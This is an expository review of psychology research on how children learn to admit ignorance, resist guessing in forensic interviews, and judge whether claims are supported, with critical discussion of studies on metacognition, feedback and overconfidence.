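McWilliams and colleagues had less success with younger children. They showed videos to 301 maltreated four- to seven-year-olds, the kind of children investigators most often need to interview, and asked them wh-questions about what they had seen. Some of the questions were about things that were not in the video, and the best response to those was to correct the interviewer. In the first study, some children practised saying "I don't know", some practised and also promised aloud to say it, and others had no instruction. In the second study, children received the "I don't know" rule, a rule to correct the interviewer, both rules or neither.

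The instructions led to fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Palo Alto University's *Color coding, numbering, and “Wh”- questions in child interviews*, which reprints parts of the paper, gives more detail on questions about things in the video. In the first study, errors fell slightly, possibly by chance, and correct answers did not fall. In the second, which had more children, both fell by similar amounts. The instructions also made children less likely to point out that something had never appeared in the video. Neither promising aloud to say "I don't know" nor adding the rule about correcting mistakes improved the results.

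A child may say "I don't know" more often because she has become better at noticing her own ignorance, or only because she has become more reluctant to answer. If she is only more reluctant, she will hold back some correct answers along with the wrong ones, which is roughly what McWilliams and colleagues observed. The six-year-olds in Waterman and Blades's 2011 study seem to have done better, since they lost no correct answers. But in earlier experiments of this kind, children answered the answerable questions almost perfectly. If the 2011 questions were similarly easy, the children may have been sure enough of those answers to give them even if they had become more cautious. Extra caution will mainly reduce correct answers about things a child half remembers. Age and maltreatment could also account for the difference between the two results.

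### From practice to the interview

Most children can follow the rule in a practice question, but it is much less clear whether they will remember to use it ten minutes later, when the questions are about something that happened to them.

In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, Brown, Lewis and colleagues (2019) studied 99 children, 44 of whom had intellectual disabilities. The children took part in a first-aid and safety lesson at school. A week later, an interviewer taught them to tell the truth, to say "I don't know" and to correct her mistakes, with one or two practice questions for each rule. She then asked about the lesson and finished with 16 suggestive questions, some of which assumed something false.

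The first practice question for the "I don't know" rule was what the interviewer had in her pocket. Among children without disabilities, 64% of those aged about five responded correctly at the first attempt, as did 88% of those aged about seven and 96% of those aged about ten. But children who did well on this question were no more likely to say "I don't know" in the interview itself. Children who did well on one rule were also no more likely to do well on another, so there was no sign that the practice questions measured a single underlying skill.

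Every child learned the rules, so the study had no untrained group and can't show whether the training increased correct "I don't know" answers or reduced correct answers to other questions. It does show that passing the practice questions is a poor predictor of what a child will do later. Brown and colleagues suggest that the practice was too unlike the interview. A child who has learned not to guess what is in a stranger's pocket may not see that the same rule applies to the colour of a bandage she wore last week.

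Children's accuracy fell from 85% in the main interview to 59% on the suggestive questions. On those questions, children who corrected the interviewer more often were also more accurate (*r* = 0.60), while those who said "I don't know" or something similar more often were less accurate (*r* = −0.45). The scoring partly explains these correlations. Brown and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of all 16 questions that a child answered correctly, so a child who said "I don't know" to a question she could have answered or corrected lost a point. When an interviewer asked which part of her arm the girl in the video had hurt, one child replied that it was a boy. "I don't know" would have been a safe response, but less informative.

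Two other studies also give little reason to expect much from short practice. Brown and colleagues describe an experiment by Meaghan Danby and others in which five- to nine-year-olds who practised the "I don't know" rule used it more in a later interview than children who only heard it, but were no more accurate. *Ground Rules in Forensic Interviews*, a thesis from New Zealand, addressed the mismatch between practice and interview by having 93 children aged five to twelve practise the rules in one of four ways, some closer to the real interview than others. The method of practice made no significant difference, but with only about 23 children in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

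Outside the laboratory, interviewers may undermine their own instructions. Earhart and colleagues read transcripts of 76 interviews that police officers and social workers in England and Wales had conducted in the 1990s with children who said they had been sexually abused. In half of the interviews, the interviewer told the child that it was fine to say "I don't know", but none of the children practised saying it. The researchers matched each of these interviews as closely as they could with one from the other half for the child's age and the type of abuse. Children who heard this instruction said "I don't know" an average of 7.05 times, and the others 7.08 times.

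When a child said "I don't know", the interviewer refused to accept it nearly 30% of the time, usually by asking about the same thing again. Most of the new questions were narrower, such as a yes-or-no question in place of a "when" question. Children then gave an answer 81% of the time. Interviewers who had stated the rule rejected "I don't know" as often as those who had not.

Earhart and colleagues couldn't check the answers, and some were probably true, since a narrower question can help a child remember. But when a child says "I don't know" and the adult immediately presses harder for an answer, the child has good reason to think the adult didn't mean what she said about guessing. The forced confabulation experiments also found that children who invent an answer under this sort of pressure can later remember it as real.

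The evidence had not become much more encouraging by 2026. In their June 2026 review, *Research on the use of ground rules in interviews with children*, Brubacher and Brown stress that practice is important but say that ground rules have limits, particularly with younger children. They put more weight on asking good questions, and call for research on how to make the ground rules work better.

### Rewards, penalties and punishment

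Children guess less when they can lose a reward for a wrong answer. Claudia Roebers and colleagues showed a video to six- to eight-year-olds and adults, then questioned them about it three weeks later. One group had to answer every question. A second group could say "I don't know". A third had the same option, but also won tokens for right answers and lost them for wrong ones, while "I don't know" left their total unchanged. The children could exchange their tokens for a prize. At every age, the group with tokens gave the best answers and said "I don't know" most often, and the group that had to answer did worst.

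If children gain as many tokens for a right answer as they lose for a wrong one, they do best by answering only when they are more likely to be right than wrong. Six-year-olds seem able to judge this well enough to benefit. But in these early experiments, the children also learned after each answer whether it was right, and this might have been what helped them. In 2005, Roebers and Wolfgang Schneider tested tokens and immediate feedback separately and together, and found that the combination worked better than either alone. Police interviewers can't use this method, because they don't know which answers are right.

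Harsher penalties do not necessarily make children more honest. *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty* (Talwar and Lee, 2011) compared 84 three- and four-year-olds from two West African schools. Teachers at one school hit, slapped or pinched children for misbehaving, while teachers at the other used scolding and time-outs. An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy and then left the room. Most of the children peeked. When the experimenter came back and asked, most of the peekers from the punitive school denied it, a significantly higher share than at the other school. The children from the punitive school were also better at keeping up the lie when she asked further questions.

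The two groups of children may have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned them to their schools at random. But a later experiment had a similar result. Talwar and colleagues (2015) gave the same kind of test to 372 children aged four to eight, and told some of the children that they would feel good about themselves if they told the truth. These children lied less when they had no reason to expect punishment than when they expected it.

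In Roebers's experiments, a child could always avoid a penalty by admitting that she didn't know, but a child who has peeked and expects a beating can avoid it only by lying. Talwar and Lee's results are also about lies, not guesses. A child who peeked knows what she did and has to hide it, whereas a child who guesses what a girl in a story had for lunch has no answer to hide. The results therefore don't show whether punishing children for wrong guesses would make them guess more or less.

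## How children learn to judge whether a claim has support

A child can follow the rule about saying "I don't know" only if she can tell when she doesn't know. Psychologists divide this skill, metacognition, into two abilities. *Monitoring* is noticing how much one knows or how likely one is to be right, and researchers usually measure it by asking a child how sure she is. *Control* is using that information to decide what to do, for example to ask for help, look again or decline to answer.

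On these measures, control appears years before monitoring. Some toddlers ask for help when they have forgotten where a toy is, but most children are about six before they admit that they don't know which of two toys is in a box. A child can't act on her uncertainty without detecting it somehow, so presumably even toddlers have some feeling of being unsure but can't yet recognise it as ignorance and say so. Researchers have looked for a similar gap in language models.

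### Acting on uncertainty

In a 2016 study by Louise Goupil and colleagues, 20-month-olds asked an adult for help when a memory task was too hard. In an earlier study by Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter, two-and-a-half-year-olds looked for more information when they didn't know where an object was hidden. Older preschoolers can also pick out which of their own answers are more likely to be right. In 2014, Emily Hembacher and Simona Ghetti gave four- and five-year-olds a memory test and let them choose which answers an experimenter would check. The answers they chose were right more often than the ones they held back.

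A toddler who asks for help may just be stuck, and not thinking about what she knows. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024), in *Three- and 5-year-old children know their current belief might be wrong*, therefore tested 77 children who had already settled on an answer. Each child looked into two boxes to find, say, a toy dog rather than a toy fox, and pointed to one. A puppet then looked too, and either agreed or pointed to the other box. Children of both ages were more likely to look again when the puppet disagreed, even though the three-year-olds failed the usual tests of understanding that beliefs can be false.

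The effect was modest. Twenty-three children looked again more often after disagreement than after agreement, 10 did the opposite, and 38 showed no difference, partly because many of them looked again nearly every time. After a disagreement, children also tended to check the puppet's box first. Helming and colleagues take this as a sign that the children were weighing the evidence, though some may simply have looked where the puppet pointed.

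### The partial-exposure task

Much of the evidence that young children overrate their own knowledge comes from a hiding game. In *Escape From Metaignorance*, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012) played it with 92 Austrian children aged about three to seven. In one version, the experimenter hid a toy the child had never seen. In another, the *partial-exposure task*, the experimenter showed the child two toys, had the child name them, and then hid one in a box behind a screen. In both versions, the experimenter asked whether the child knew which toy was inside.

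Children who had seen no toys nearly always said they didn't know. The youngest group, most of them three, were right 97% of the time. But after seeing two toys, children under six admitted they didn't know only 30% of the time, compared with 94% for six- and seven-year-olds. Nearly all the improvement came between ages five (35%) and six (93%).

The older children were less careful than these figures suggest. When a child claimed to know, the experimenter asked whether she really knew or was just guessing, and a child who now said she was guessing got full credit. Twenty-three of the 40 six- and seven-year-olds needed this second question at least once, and 21 of them then admitted they had guessed. Only five of 45 younger children who claimed to know admitted this when asked. Many six-year-olds therefore still claim knowledge they don't have at first, but unlike five-year-olds, they will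 usually withdraw the claim if someone questions it.

The younger children's answers were not just guesses that they took for granted everyone would recognise, since they denied guessing when asked. Nor were they simply trying to look clever, because then they should also have bluffed when they had seen no toys. Rohwer and colleagues considered two other explanations:

- The child judges the risk of being wrong, and thinks that one chance in two is good enough to count as knowing.
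- The child checks only whether a plausible answer comes easily to mind, and mistakes this "feeling of competence" for knowledge.

To separate these explanations, they ran a second experiment in which 101 children saw two, three, five or ten toys before one was hidden. With ten toys, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so a child who judges risk should be more cautious than with two. The number of toys made no reliable difference at any age, which favours the second explanation. That explanation also fits children's readiness to answer yes-or-no questions, which supply a plausible answer much as the two toys do.

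Penalties don't seem to stop children from guessing before they reach school age. In pilot studies with 57 children, Rohwer and colleagues hid either a toy cat or a toy dog in an animal house and let the child leave a fish, a bone or both. Children won a star for leaving both and lost one for leaving a single food, but those below school age still tended to choose one. In Roebers's experiments, the children who guessed less when they lost tokens for wrong answers were at least six.

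Children are better at judging what other people know than what they know themselves. In an earlier version of the game by Beate Sodian and Heinz Wimmer (1987), between a third and a half of four-year-olds said they knew the colour of a hidden ball when they could not have known. Only a quarter said a puppet in the same position knew. Rohwer and colleagues suggest that children judge another person's knowledge by whether that person saw what happened, but judge their own by how easily an answer comes to mind. If so, five-year-olds already have a good test for knowledge but don't yet use it on themselves.

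A long-term study of 67 German children gives some support to the idea that these skills are connected. In *Knowing minds*, Kloo, Sodian and colleagues (2021) gave the partial-exposure task to children aged five years and nine months. Those who had been better at two and a half at working out what another person could see were more likely to admit their ignorance (*r* = 0.35), and the link remained after allowing for verbal ability and self-control. The link was modest, however, and understanding of false beliefs predicted success when measured at five but not at four or at the time of the task. The paper gives the children's average score as 1.24 out of 2 in one place and 1.63 in another, so they were right about 62% or 82% of the time. Either figure is much higher than the 35% that Rohwer and colleagues found among five-year-olds, though the German children were a few months older on average.

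The results of two 1989 studies conflict more sharply, because even three-year-olds in those studies did well after seeing several possible objects. Rohwer and colleagues think those children paid less attention to the objects, so no answer came readily to mind. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the conflicting results and did not test it.

### Telling someone who needs to know

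*Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* suggests that children younger than six have some sense of their ignorance in the partial-exposure task. The researchers played the game with 18 three-year-olds and 18 four-year-olds, but first asked them to help Max, an adult who couldn't see the box and wanted to know what was inside. If a child refused, the experimenter would tell him instead. The children agreed to inform Max on 63% of trials when they had watched the toy go in, 47% when they had seen two possible toys and 33% when they had seen none.

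Afterwards, the experimenter played the game again with the same children and asked them directly whether they knew what was in the box. They did well when they had seen the toy go in or had seen no toys, but often claimed to know when they had seen two. When asked to inform Max, the four-year-olds shrugged, tilted or shook their heads, or looked away more often if they lacked full knowledge. The three-year-olds' gestures didn't vary reliably with what they knew.

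The gap between the two tasks is probably smaller than it looks. When children knew the answer, they still refused to tell Max on 37% of trials, perhaps because they were shy or expected the experimenter to do it. When they didn't know, the researchers scored every refusal as correct, so a shy child would appear to know that she didn't know. But shyness can't easily explain why children agreed to tell Max less often the less they knew, since it should have affected all three conditions equally.

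Even if the gap is real, it may have little to do with implicit awareness. A child has to name a toy to help Max, and with two equally good candidates she may notice that she can't choose, but she can say "yes, I know" without choosing anything. The children may also have taken more care because Max needed the answer. This would fit Waterman and Blades's finding that six-year-olds said "I don't know" more often after hearing that the interviewer hadn't been at the event.

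### What a surprise can do

If children overrate their knowledge because answers come easily to mind, they might learn caution from seeing such an answer turn out wrong. Lapidow, Killeen and Walker (2022), in *Learning to recognize uncertainty vs. recognizing uncertainty to learn*, tested this idea with 43 four- and five-year-olds. They showed each child a picture of a shape, such as a heart, and three paper windows. One window was clear, one had a bar covering part of the shape, and one was completely covered. For each window, the child pointed to one of three faces to show how sure she was that the heart was behind it. The experimenter then revealed all three shapes.

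There were three rounds, each with a new shape. In one of the first two, the shape behind the bar turned out to have a piece missing, exactly where the bar had hidden it. The experimenter never told the children whether their ratings were good ones. These are the ratings from the first round, before the experimenter had revealed anything, and from the third, after the surprise:

| Window | Round | Very sure | A little bit sure | Not sure at all |
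|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | First | 28 | 8 | 7 |
| Partly covered | First | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| Fully covered | First | 26 | 13 | 4 |
| Clear | Third | 37 | 3 | 3 |
| Partly covered | Third | 19 | 13 | 11 |
| Fully covered | Third | 14 | 13 | 16 |

At first, the children were about as confident of a shape they couldn't see as of one in plain view. By the third round, they were much more confident about the clear window than about either of the other two windows. Their confidence about the clear window had risen, so they had not simply become more timid.

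But the surprise itself may not have taught them this. In the first round, 15 of the 43 children said they were less than very sure about a shape that was right in front of them. Some of them probably hadn't understood the question or the faces, and part of the later improvement may be that they now did. Every child also saw an ordinary reveal in which the odd shape was behind the fully covered window. That alone could have taught them to doubt covered windows, and the experiment had no comparison group that saw only ordinary reveals. The surprise always involved the partly covered window, yet the fall in confidence about that window was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

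In a second experiment, Lapidow and colleagues asked 45 other children of the same ages which window they should look behind to find out more. Twenty-nine chose the fully covered window, 11 the partly covered one and five the clear one. The children had seen no surprises, so they seem to have recognised where there was something to learn without being taught. Here again children did better at control than at monitoring, but as usual the comparison is uneven, because "where should we look?" is an easier question than "how sure are you?" A child might choose the covered window because covered things are interesting, without thinking about what she knows.

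### Judging other people's claims

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain rules, which he called maxims. His two maxims about the quality of what a speaker says are to be truthful and to say only what one has adequate evidence for. An unsupported claim breaks the second.

Children begin to notice false statements very early. Toddlers look longer when someone calls a familiar object by the wrong name, and two-year-olds reject the name. Children find it harder to use this ability when they can't see the truth for themselves. Eskritt, Whalen and Lee (2008), in *Preschoolers can recognize violations of the Gricean maxims*, hid a sticker under one of four cups and let three- to five-year-olds ask one of two puppets for help. For some children, one puppet always told the truth and the other always named the wrong cup. After four demonstrations,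 only 56% of these children asked the truthful puppet, which was not reliably better than chance. Four- and five-year-olds preferred the truthful puppet after a few more turns, and three-year-olds took a little longer.

The children won a sticker whenever they found it, so they could have learned which puppet was useful without thinking about truth. Eskritt and colleagues tested other children on Grice's rules about being relevant and giving enough information, but not on the rule about evidence. A puppet that guessed would have tested that rule better, because it would sometimes have been right.

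Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Children's evaluation of verified and unverified claims*, came closer to testing that rule. In their first experiment, 48 children aged four to seven saw a puppet find four strange containers. The puppet looked in all of them, in one or in none, and then announced what all four contained. The announcement could have been true in every case. The children rated how "okay" it was to say this from 1 to 6, giving an average of 4.5 when the puppet had looked in every container, 3.2 when it had looked in one and 2.8 when it had looked in none. In a second experiment, 72 children aged three to five gave 4.4 to speakers who had looked and 3.6 to those who hadn't.

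Even three-year-olds therefore seem to think a claim is better when the speaker has checked it, but few could say why. On average, three-year-olds mentioned looking or knowing in about 0.3 of six explanations, compared with 2.6 for five-year-olds. No age group was very strict. Unverified claims scored near the middle of the scale, and six- and seven-year-olds were slightly more lenient than younger children. "Okay" is also vague, since a child might use it to mean that a claim is normal, likely to be true or allowed. Butler and colleagues did not test whether children object to unsupported claims without being asked.

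Children under about four and a half do worse when they have to contradict a speaker who claims to know something. In *Older (but not younger) preschoolers reject incorrect knowledge claims* (Fedra and Schmidt, 2019), an experimenter hid a gem in one of two boxes while one puppet watched and another faced away. Each puppet then said that it knew where the gem was, and the experimenter asked the child whether that puppet knew. Children of all ages accepted the claim of the puppet that had watched. Only the older preschoolers reliably rejected the other puppet's claim, although a fair number of the younger ones also rejected it and gave a good reason.

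This doesn't necessarily conflict with the three-year-olds' ratings in Butler's experiment. A child can rate a speaker who hasn't looked slightly lower and still not be ready to say that the speaker is wrong about its own knowledge. Young children also tend to trust what people tell them. Mascaro and Morin (2015) note in *Epistemology for Beginners* that children under five find it hard to treat assertions as false, even though their own, simpler tests show that three-year-olds understand what falsehood is.

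Hearing false statements makes children check new claims more thoroughly. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024), 122 children aged four to seven heard statements that were all true or included some they could tell were false. They then judged whether a claim about something unfamiliar was true. Those who had heard false statements looked at more evidence before deciding, and the more false statements they had heard, the more evidence they looked at. These errors were other people's, while in Lapidow's experiment a child's own expectation failed. Both results suggest that children raise their standards when they can see mistakes.

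Children get better with age at saying what is wrong with a claim and how to test it. *When children can explain why they believe a claim* (Hermansen, Mathisen and Ronfard, 2024) describes a study in which 174 Norwegian children aged four to seven heard surprising claims, such as that the smallest of three rocks was much heavier than the others. Older children doubted these claims more often, gave better reasons and were more likely to suggest a proper test, such as lifting all three rocks.

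The researchers had also expected older children to say more often that they were unsure, but they said so less often. Four-year-olds were surest when they believed a claim, and seven-year-olds were surest when they rejected one. The older children were not necessarily overconfident, since a seven-year-old has lifted many rocks and has good reason to doubt that the smallest is the heaviest. Researchers therefore can't measure how well a child judges evidence by counting how often she says "not sure".

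### Thinking that one understands

After children learn not to claim they know which toy is in a box, they still overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found the same overestimation in adults and called it the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People rated how well they understood devices such as zippers and toilets, tried to explain how they worked, and then lowered their ratings. The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and absent for procedures.

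In 2004, Candice Mills and Keil found the same illusion in second and fourth graders, roughly seven to ten years old. These children also lowered their ratings of how well they understood mechanical devices after trying to explain them, but they did not show the illusion about procedures.

The cause may be similar to the one Rohwer and colleagues propose for five-year-olds. A child who has used a zipper hundreds of times can easily picture it closing, and may mistake this for knowing what makes the teeth lock together. It is easier for her to notice that she doesn't know a capital city, because no name comes to mind. Trying to explain how the zipper works would show her that she doesn't fully understand it, but adults don't often ask a child for an explanation once she has said she understands.

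## Why this learning takes years

By the age of five, most children can tell fantasy from fact, but many will still say they know which of two toys is in a closed box. A good explanation has to cover both why children guess and why they take so long to stop. Researchers have suggested that children feel no need to check their ideas until other people challenge them, that they take a question as a demand for an answer, that the necessary brain systems mature late, that adults correct the wrong things, and that overconfidence benefits young learners.

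### Inventing and verifying

In *Judgment and Reasoning in the Child*, Piaget (1928) separates two functions of intelligence, inventing solutions and verifying them. He thought children invent from early on but feel little need to verify before they are seven or eight. In one standard test, an examiner shows two boxes of the same size to a child of four or five and asks which is heavier. The child points to one at once, without lifting either. Young children can easily finish the sentence "The man fell off his bicycle because...", but they find "Half of nine is not four because..." absurd. One answer was "because he can't count", which explains how someone might make the mistake but doesn't prove that half of nine is not four.

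Piaget gave two reasons for the delay. Children use thinking to satisfy their wishes, as in play, before they use it to find the truth, and people of any age tend to believe their own ideas as soon as they have them. Experience corrects children less than one might expect, because parents meet most of their needs. A six-year-old who thinks that people dug all the lakes loses nothing by being wrong. Piaget thought that children start to check their ideas when they meet people who think differently. He wrote that "proof is the outcome of argument" and described reasoning as an argument we have with ourselves.

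If he was right, disagreement should make children check their beliefs at a younger age than conflicting physical evidence does. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of both on three-year-olds, five-year-olds and great apes. In the physical test, a participant looked through windows in two boxes and chose the box with the larger reward. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show a second pair of windows, which sometimes had lenses that made the larger reward look smaller. Before choosing again, the participant could peek in from above. Apes and five-year-olds peeked more when the two views conflicted, but three-year-olds did not.

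In the social test, the participant saw a reward go into one box and then watched a partner choose the other. This time the three-year-olds also peeked more after a conflict, but the conflict had little effect on the apes. The apes tended to follow a partner's choice when they had no information of their own, so they were not simply ignoring their partners.

This gives Piaget some support, but the two tests differ in more than the source of the conflict. A three-year-old may find it harder to compare sizes from two angles than to remember which box held a reward, or may think the reward really shrank. O'Madagain and colleagues found the contrast only when they analysed both tests together. Neither test alone showed a reliable difference between the groups.

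The apes' behaviour doesn't fit Piaget's account well. The apes checked evidence even though they don't argue about it as people do, so argument can't be the only source of the need to verify. Children also start checking before they are seven. Hermansen and colleagues mention infants who saw a toy train float in mid-air and then chose to examine it rather than play with a new toy.

However, disagreement can make children less sure of a belief they have no good reason to hold. *Disagreement prompts young children's metacognitive reflection* (Langenhoff, 2024) describes two experiments, each with 68 children aged four to six. The children found that blue squares made a machine play music. They couldn't tell whether the colour or the shape mattered, but most were fairly sure of the answer they chose. An adult then agreed or disagreed with them.

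Disagreement with an adult who knew no more than the child lowered the children's average confidence only from 3.24 to 3.03 on a four-point scale, a drop that could easily be chance. Disagreement with an adult whom the experimenter had introduced as an expert lowered it from 3.53 to 2.41. Children who disagreed with the expert also spent an average of 64 seconds trying to open a box they thought held the answer, compared with 38 seconds for those whose expert had agreed.

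These children seem to have given the most weight to people who knew more than they did. If so, arguments between equally ignorant five-year-olds may not teach them much caution, although Langenhoff tested only disagreements with adults. An experiment by Willem Doise and Gabriel Mugny (1978) is more encouraging. Five- to eight-year-olds worked on a spatial puzzle with a partner, and later worked alone. Those whose partner had seen the puzzle differently improved more than those whose partner had agreed with them. But solving a puzzle is a different skill from admitting ignorance, and none of these experiments shows that children learn to verify through years of argument.

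### Answering because an adult asked

A child may know that she is guessing and answer anyway because an adult seems to want an answer. If so, she should guess less when the adult gives her a reason to hold back. Six-year-olds did say "I don't know" more often after hearing that the interviewer had missed the event.

Some preschoolers will comply with much stranger requests. Schacter and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which an examiner asked 110 children aged four and a half to do 12 things, including six that parents usually punish, such as pouring cranberry juice onto a table. She handed each child a photograph of herself and said, "Tear up my favorite photograph." Every child in the shy, inhibited group tore it. More of the bolder children hesitated and asked why, and three refused. Schacter and colleagues suspect that inhibited children would be more likely to go along with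 suggestive questions too, but the study did not test this.

A wish to comply can't explain the results of the hiding game, though. Most children under six claimed to know what was in the box after seeing two toys, but hardly any did after seeing none, even though the experimenter asked the same question both times. He asked only whether the child knew, so a child who had seen no toys could still have pleased him by saying yes.

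This explanation also doesn't account well for the delay. A misunderstanding about what adults want should clear up soon after someone explains it, but merely telling preschoolers the rule about "I don't know" did little. Perhaps children don't believe the rule because parents and teachers keep asking questions just to get them to try. The wish to comply explains why children guess more with some interviewers than with others, but it doesn't explain well why five-year-olds guess so much more than seven-year-olds.

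### Memory for sources and the frontal lobes

The frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, mature slowly. Schacter and colleagues consider whether this is why young children have trouble keeping track of what they know. They compare preschoolers with adults who have damage to these lobes, and find three kinds of error in both groups:

- *source amnesia*, or remembering a fact but not where it came from
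- confabulation
- *false recognition*, or mistaking something new for something one has seen before

Young children most resemble patients with frontal lobe damage in their source amnesia, which means remembering a fact but not how they learned it. Patients with damage only to the front part of the frontal lobes can have this problem, and they are also poor at judging how well they will remember something. In a 1988 study by Alison Gopnik and Peter Graf, children found out what was in some drawers by looking, by being told or by working it out from a clue. Asked straight afterwards how they knew, two-thirds of the three-year-olds couldn't say, while most of the five-year-olds could. Marjorie Taylor and colleagues taught four- and five-year-olds new facts, and minutes later many of the children said they had known them for a long time.

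A child who can't remember how she came to believe something can't easily tell whether she has good grounds for it. If she can't distinguish what her teacher told her from what she has just made up, both will seem like things she knows.

Young children's confabulations also resemble Henry's. In one group of experiments, researchers asked preschoolers over several weeks to picture events that had never happened, and some ended up telling detailed stories about them. When an interviewer pointed out that a child's mother had been there and hadn't seen it happen, the child might reply that Mommy had left by then, rather like Henry explaining that he had adopted his four children.

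The psychologist Morris Moscovitch suggests that memories still come to mind automatically in patients who confabulate, but that they no longer check where a memory came from or whether it is plausible. A similar failure to check would explain why five-year-olds mistake an answer that comes easily to mind for knowledge.

If the speed of this learning depends on how fast the frontal lobes mature, children should improve gradually, with some abilities maturing years before others, and teaching should make only a limited difference. The anatomy roughly fits this. The density of nerve cells in the frontal cortex doesn't reach adult levels until about age seven, and the nerve fibres there keep gaining insulation into adulthood. Marlene Kates and Moscovitch gave children aged five to eleven several tests of memory for order, which frontal damage impairs in adults. Five-year-olds did badly on all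 of them. Children reached adult levels on one test between five and seven, on another between seven and nine, and on a third between nine and eleven.

But Schacter and colleagues call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Five-year-olds may fail a test because it is too hard for them, not for the reason that patients fail it. None of these studies directly linked children's errors to the state of their frontal lobes. Unlike patients, who confabulate without encouragement, children rarely produce long false stories unless adults press them with misleading questions or ask them to keep imagining the event.

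Young children's quick gains from training also suggest that an immature brain doesn't entirely prevent them from learning not to make unsupported claims. Three- to five-year-olds said "I don't know" more appropriately after 20 minutes with a fox puppet, too short a time for their frontal lobes to have matured much. Late maturation probably does make the skill harder to learn and to use consistently.

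### What adults correct

Adults may also be slow to teach the skill. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents' approval or disapproval of what a child said didn't depend on its grammar. Parents seemed to care more about its meaning. *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman, 1984) found the same in 40 mother-child pairs, ten at each age from two to five. A parent might say "yes" to "That a doggy" about a dog, and "no" to "That is a dog" about a sheep.

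Most children have the basic grammar of their language by about five, when many still claim to know which toy is in the box. If children learned mainly from approval, they should learn to say only what is true before they learn to speak grammatically. Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found that mothers of two-year-olds repeated their children's ungrammatical sentences more often than their grammatical ones. This might help children learn grammar by drawing attention to their errors, but it was unclear whether the children could make use of it.

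Children also get far more useful examples of grammar than of when to say "I don't know." Nearly every sentence a child hears shows how the language works, and the same rules apply to everyone who speaks it. But when her father says he doesn't know where the keys are, a child learns that he lacks this information, and she may have seen the keys herself. She has to learn when to say "I don't know" from her own knowledge, which nobody else can observe.

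Parents' corrections also tend to be aimed at falsehood, and many unsupported claims are true. Suppose a child guesses at yes-or-no questions and is right half the time. If her mother responded to every guess as the mothers in Bonawitz's recordings did, 46% of the guesses would earn approval and about 33% would meet with a correction. Counting "I don't know" as zero, her average gain from a guess would be:

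gain = 0.46 × (value of approval) − 0.33 × (cost of a correction)

A child gains by guessing unless a correction bothers her about 1.4 times as much as approval pleases her, so even an attentive mother who never approves of a wrong answer could teach her child to guess. The figure is rough because it comes from a small set of recordings and leaves out the neutral replies. The mother would also correct honest mistakes, such as the one made by the child who saw the duck go into the box. To correct unsupported claims as well as false ones, a parent would have to ask "How do you know?" even when the answer is right.

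Weather forecasters, a standard example of well-calibrated experts, get much better feedback than children do. A forecaster finds out within a day whether it rained. After several hundred forecasts, she can check how well calibrated she is, and a few lucky guesses will hardly affect the result. Experts in some other fields get less feedback. A doctor who sends a patient to another hospital, for example, may never hear whether her diagnosis was right. Children get even less, because they seldom say how sure they are and nobody keeps a record.

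If poor feedback were the main obstacle, fast and clear feedback should quickly make children more realistic. Xia, Poorthuis and colleagues (2021), in *Young children's overestimation of performance*, tested this with 101 Chinese and 98 Dutch children aged four and five. Each child placed a flag to show how far she thought she could throw a heavy ball, then threw it. An experimenter marked where it landed and left the marker in place while she made her next prediction. In a second task, the children predicted how many of 15 pictures they would remember, again with their previous result in view.

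| Attempt | Predicted throw | Actual throw | Pictures predicted | Pictures remembered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 2.98 m | 1.16 m | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Second | 2.19 m | 1.19 m | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Third | 2.27 m | 1.29 m | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Fourth | 2.33 m | no throw | 7.6 | no test |

The children became somewhat more realistic about throwing after the first attempt, although the change was statistically reliable only in the Chinese group. They then stopped improving and still expected to throw nearly twice as far as they could. On the memory task, their predictions rose while their results fell.

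Wishful thinking doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the children were about as optimistic about another child's throws as about their own, and more optimistic about another child's memory. Preschoolers don't simply forget how they did, either. Earlier studies found that even four-year-olds can usually report their last result but still expect to do better next time.

Longer practice doesn't necessarily help either. According to *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring*, preschoolers remain overconfident over several rounds of testing, whereas older children and adults tend to become underconfident. Feedback may even do harm. *Performance Feedback Triggers Liberal Detection and Perceptual Confidence Biases in Early Childhood* reports that feedback meant to reduce seven-year-olds' overconfidence biased their confidence instead.

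These results count against the idea that clear feedback is enough, although three throws are very few compared with a forecaster's years of practice, and predicting a throw is not the same as knowing what is in a box. A four-year-old also has to use what she sees to change her next prediction, and she often doesn't. Older children seem better at this, since the six- to eight-year-olds in Roebers's token experiments did best with both feedback and penalties.

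### Whether overconfidence helps children learn

The psychologist David Bjorklund has argued that overconfidence helps children get better at things, because they keep trying when they might give up if they knew how bad they were. On this view, it may be a good thing that children take years to become realistic about their abilities.

The best-known evidence comes from *The adaptive nature of children's overestimation in a strategic memory task* (Shin, Bjorklund and Beck, 2007). Children in kindergarten, first grade and third grade predicted how many items they would remember, then tried to recall them, over five rounds with new items each time. Recall improved more, or declined less, by the last two rounds among the children who had overestimated most in the first two.

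Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, found that the method of analysis can produce this result by itself. Each child has two scores:

overconfidence = prediction − early recall

improvement = later recall − early recall

Suppose two children usually remember six words, and both predict they will remember eight. One starts badly and remembers four, so her overconfidence score is four. The other starts well and remembers eight, so her score is zero. In the later rounds both remember six. The "overconfident" child has improved by two words and the "realistic" one has declined by two, although they are equally good at the task and made the same prediction.

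In general, bad luck at the start raises both scores. If luck in the early rounds is unrelated to a child's predictions and to her later luck, it increases the covariance between the scores by its own variance. The scores can therefore be positively correlated even if overconfidence has no effect on learning.

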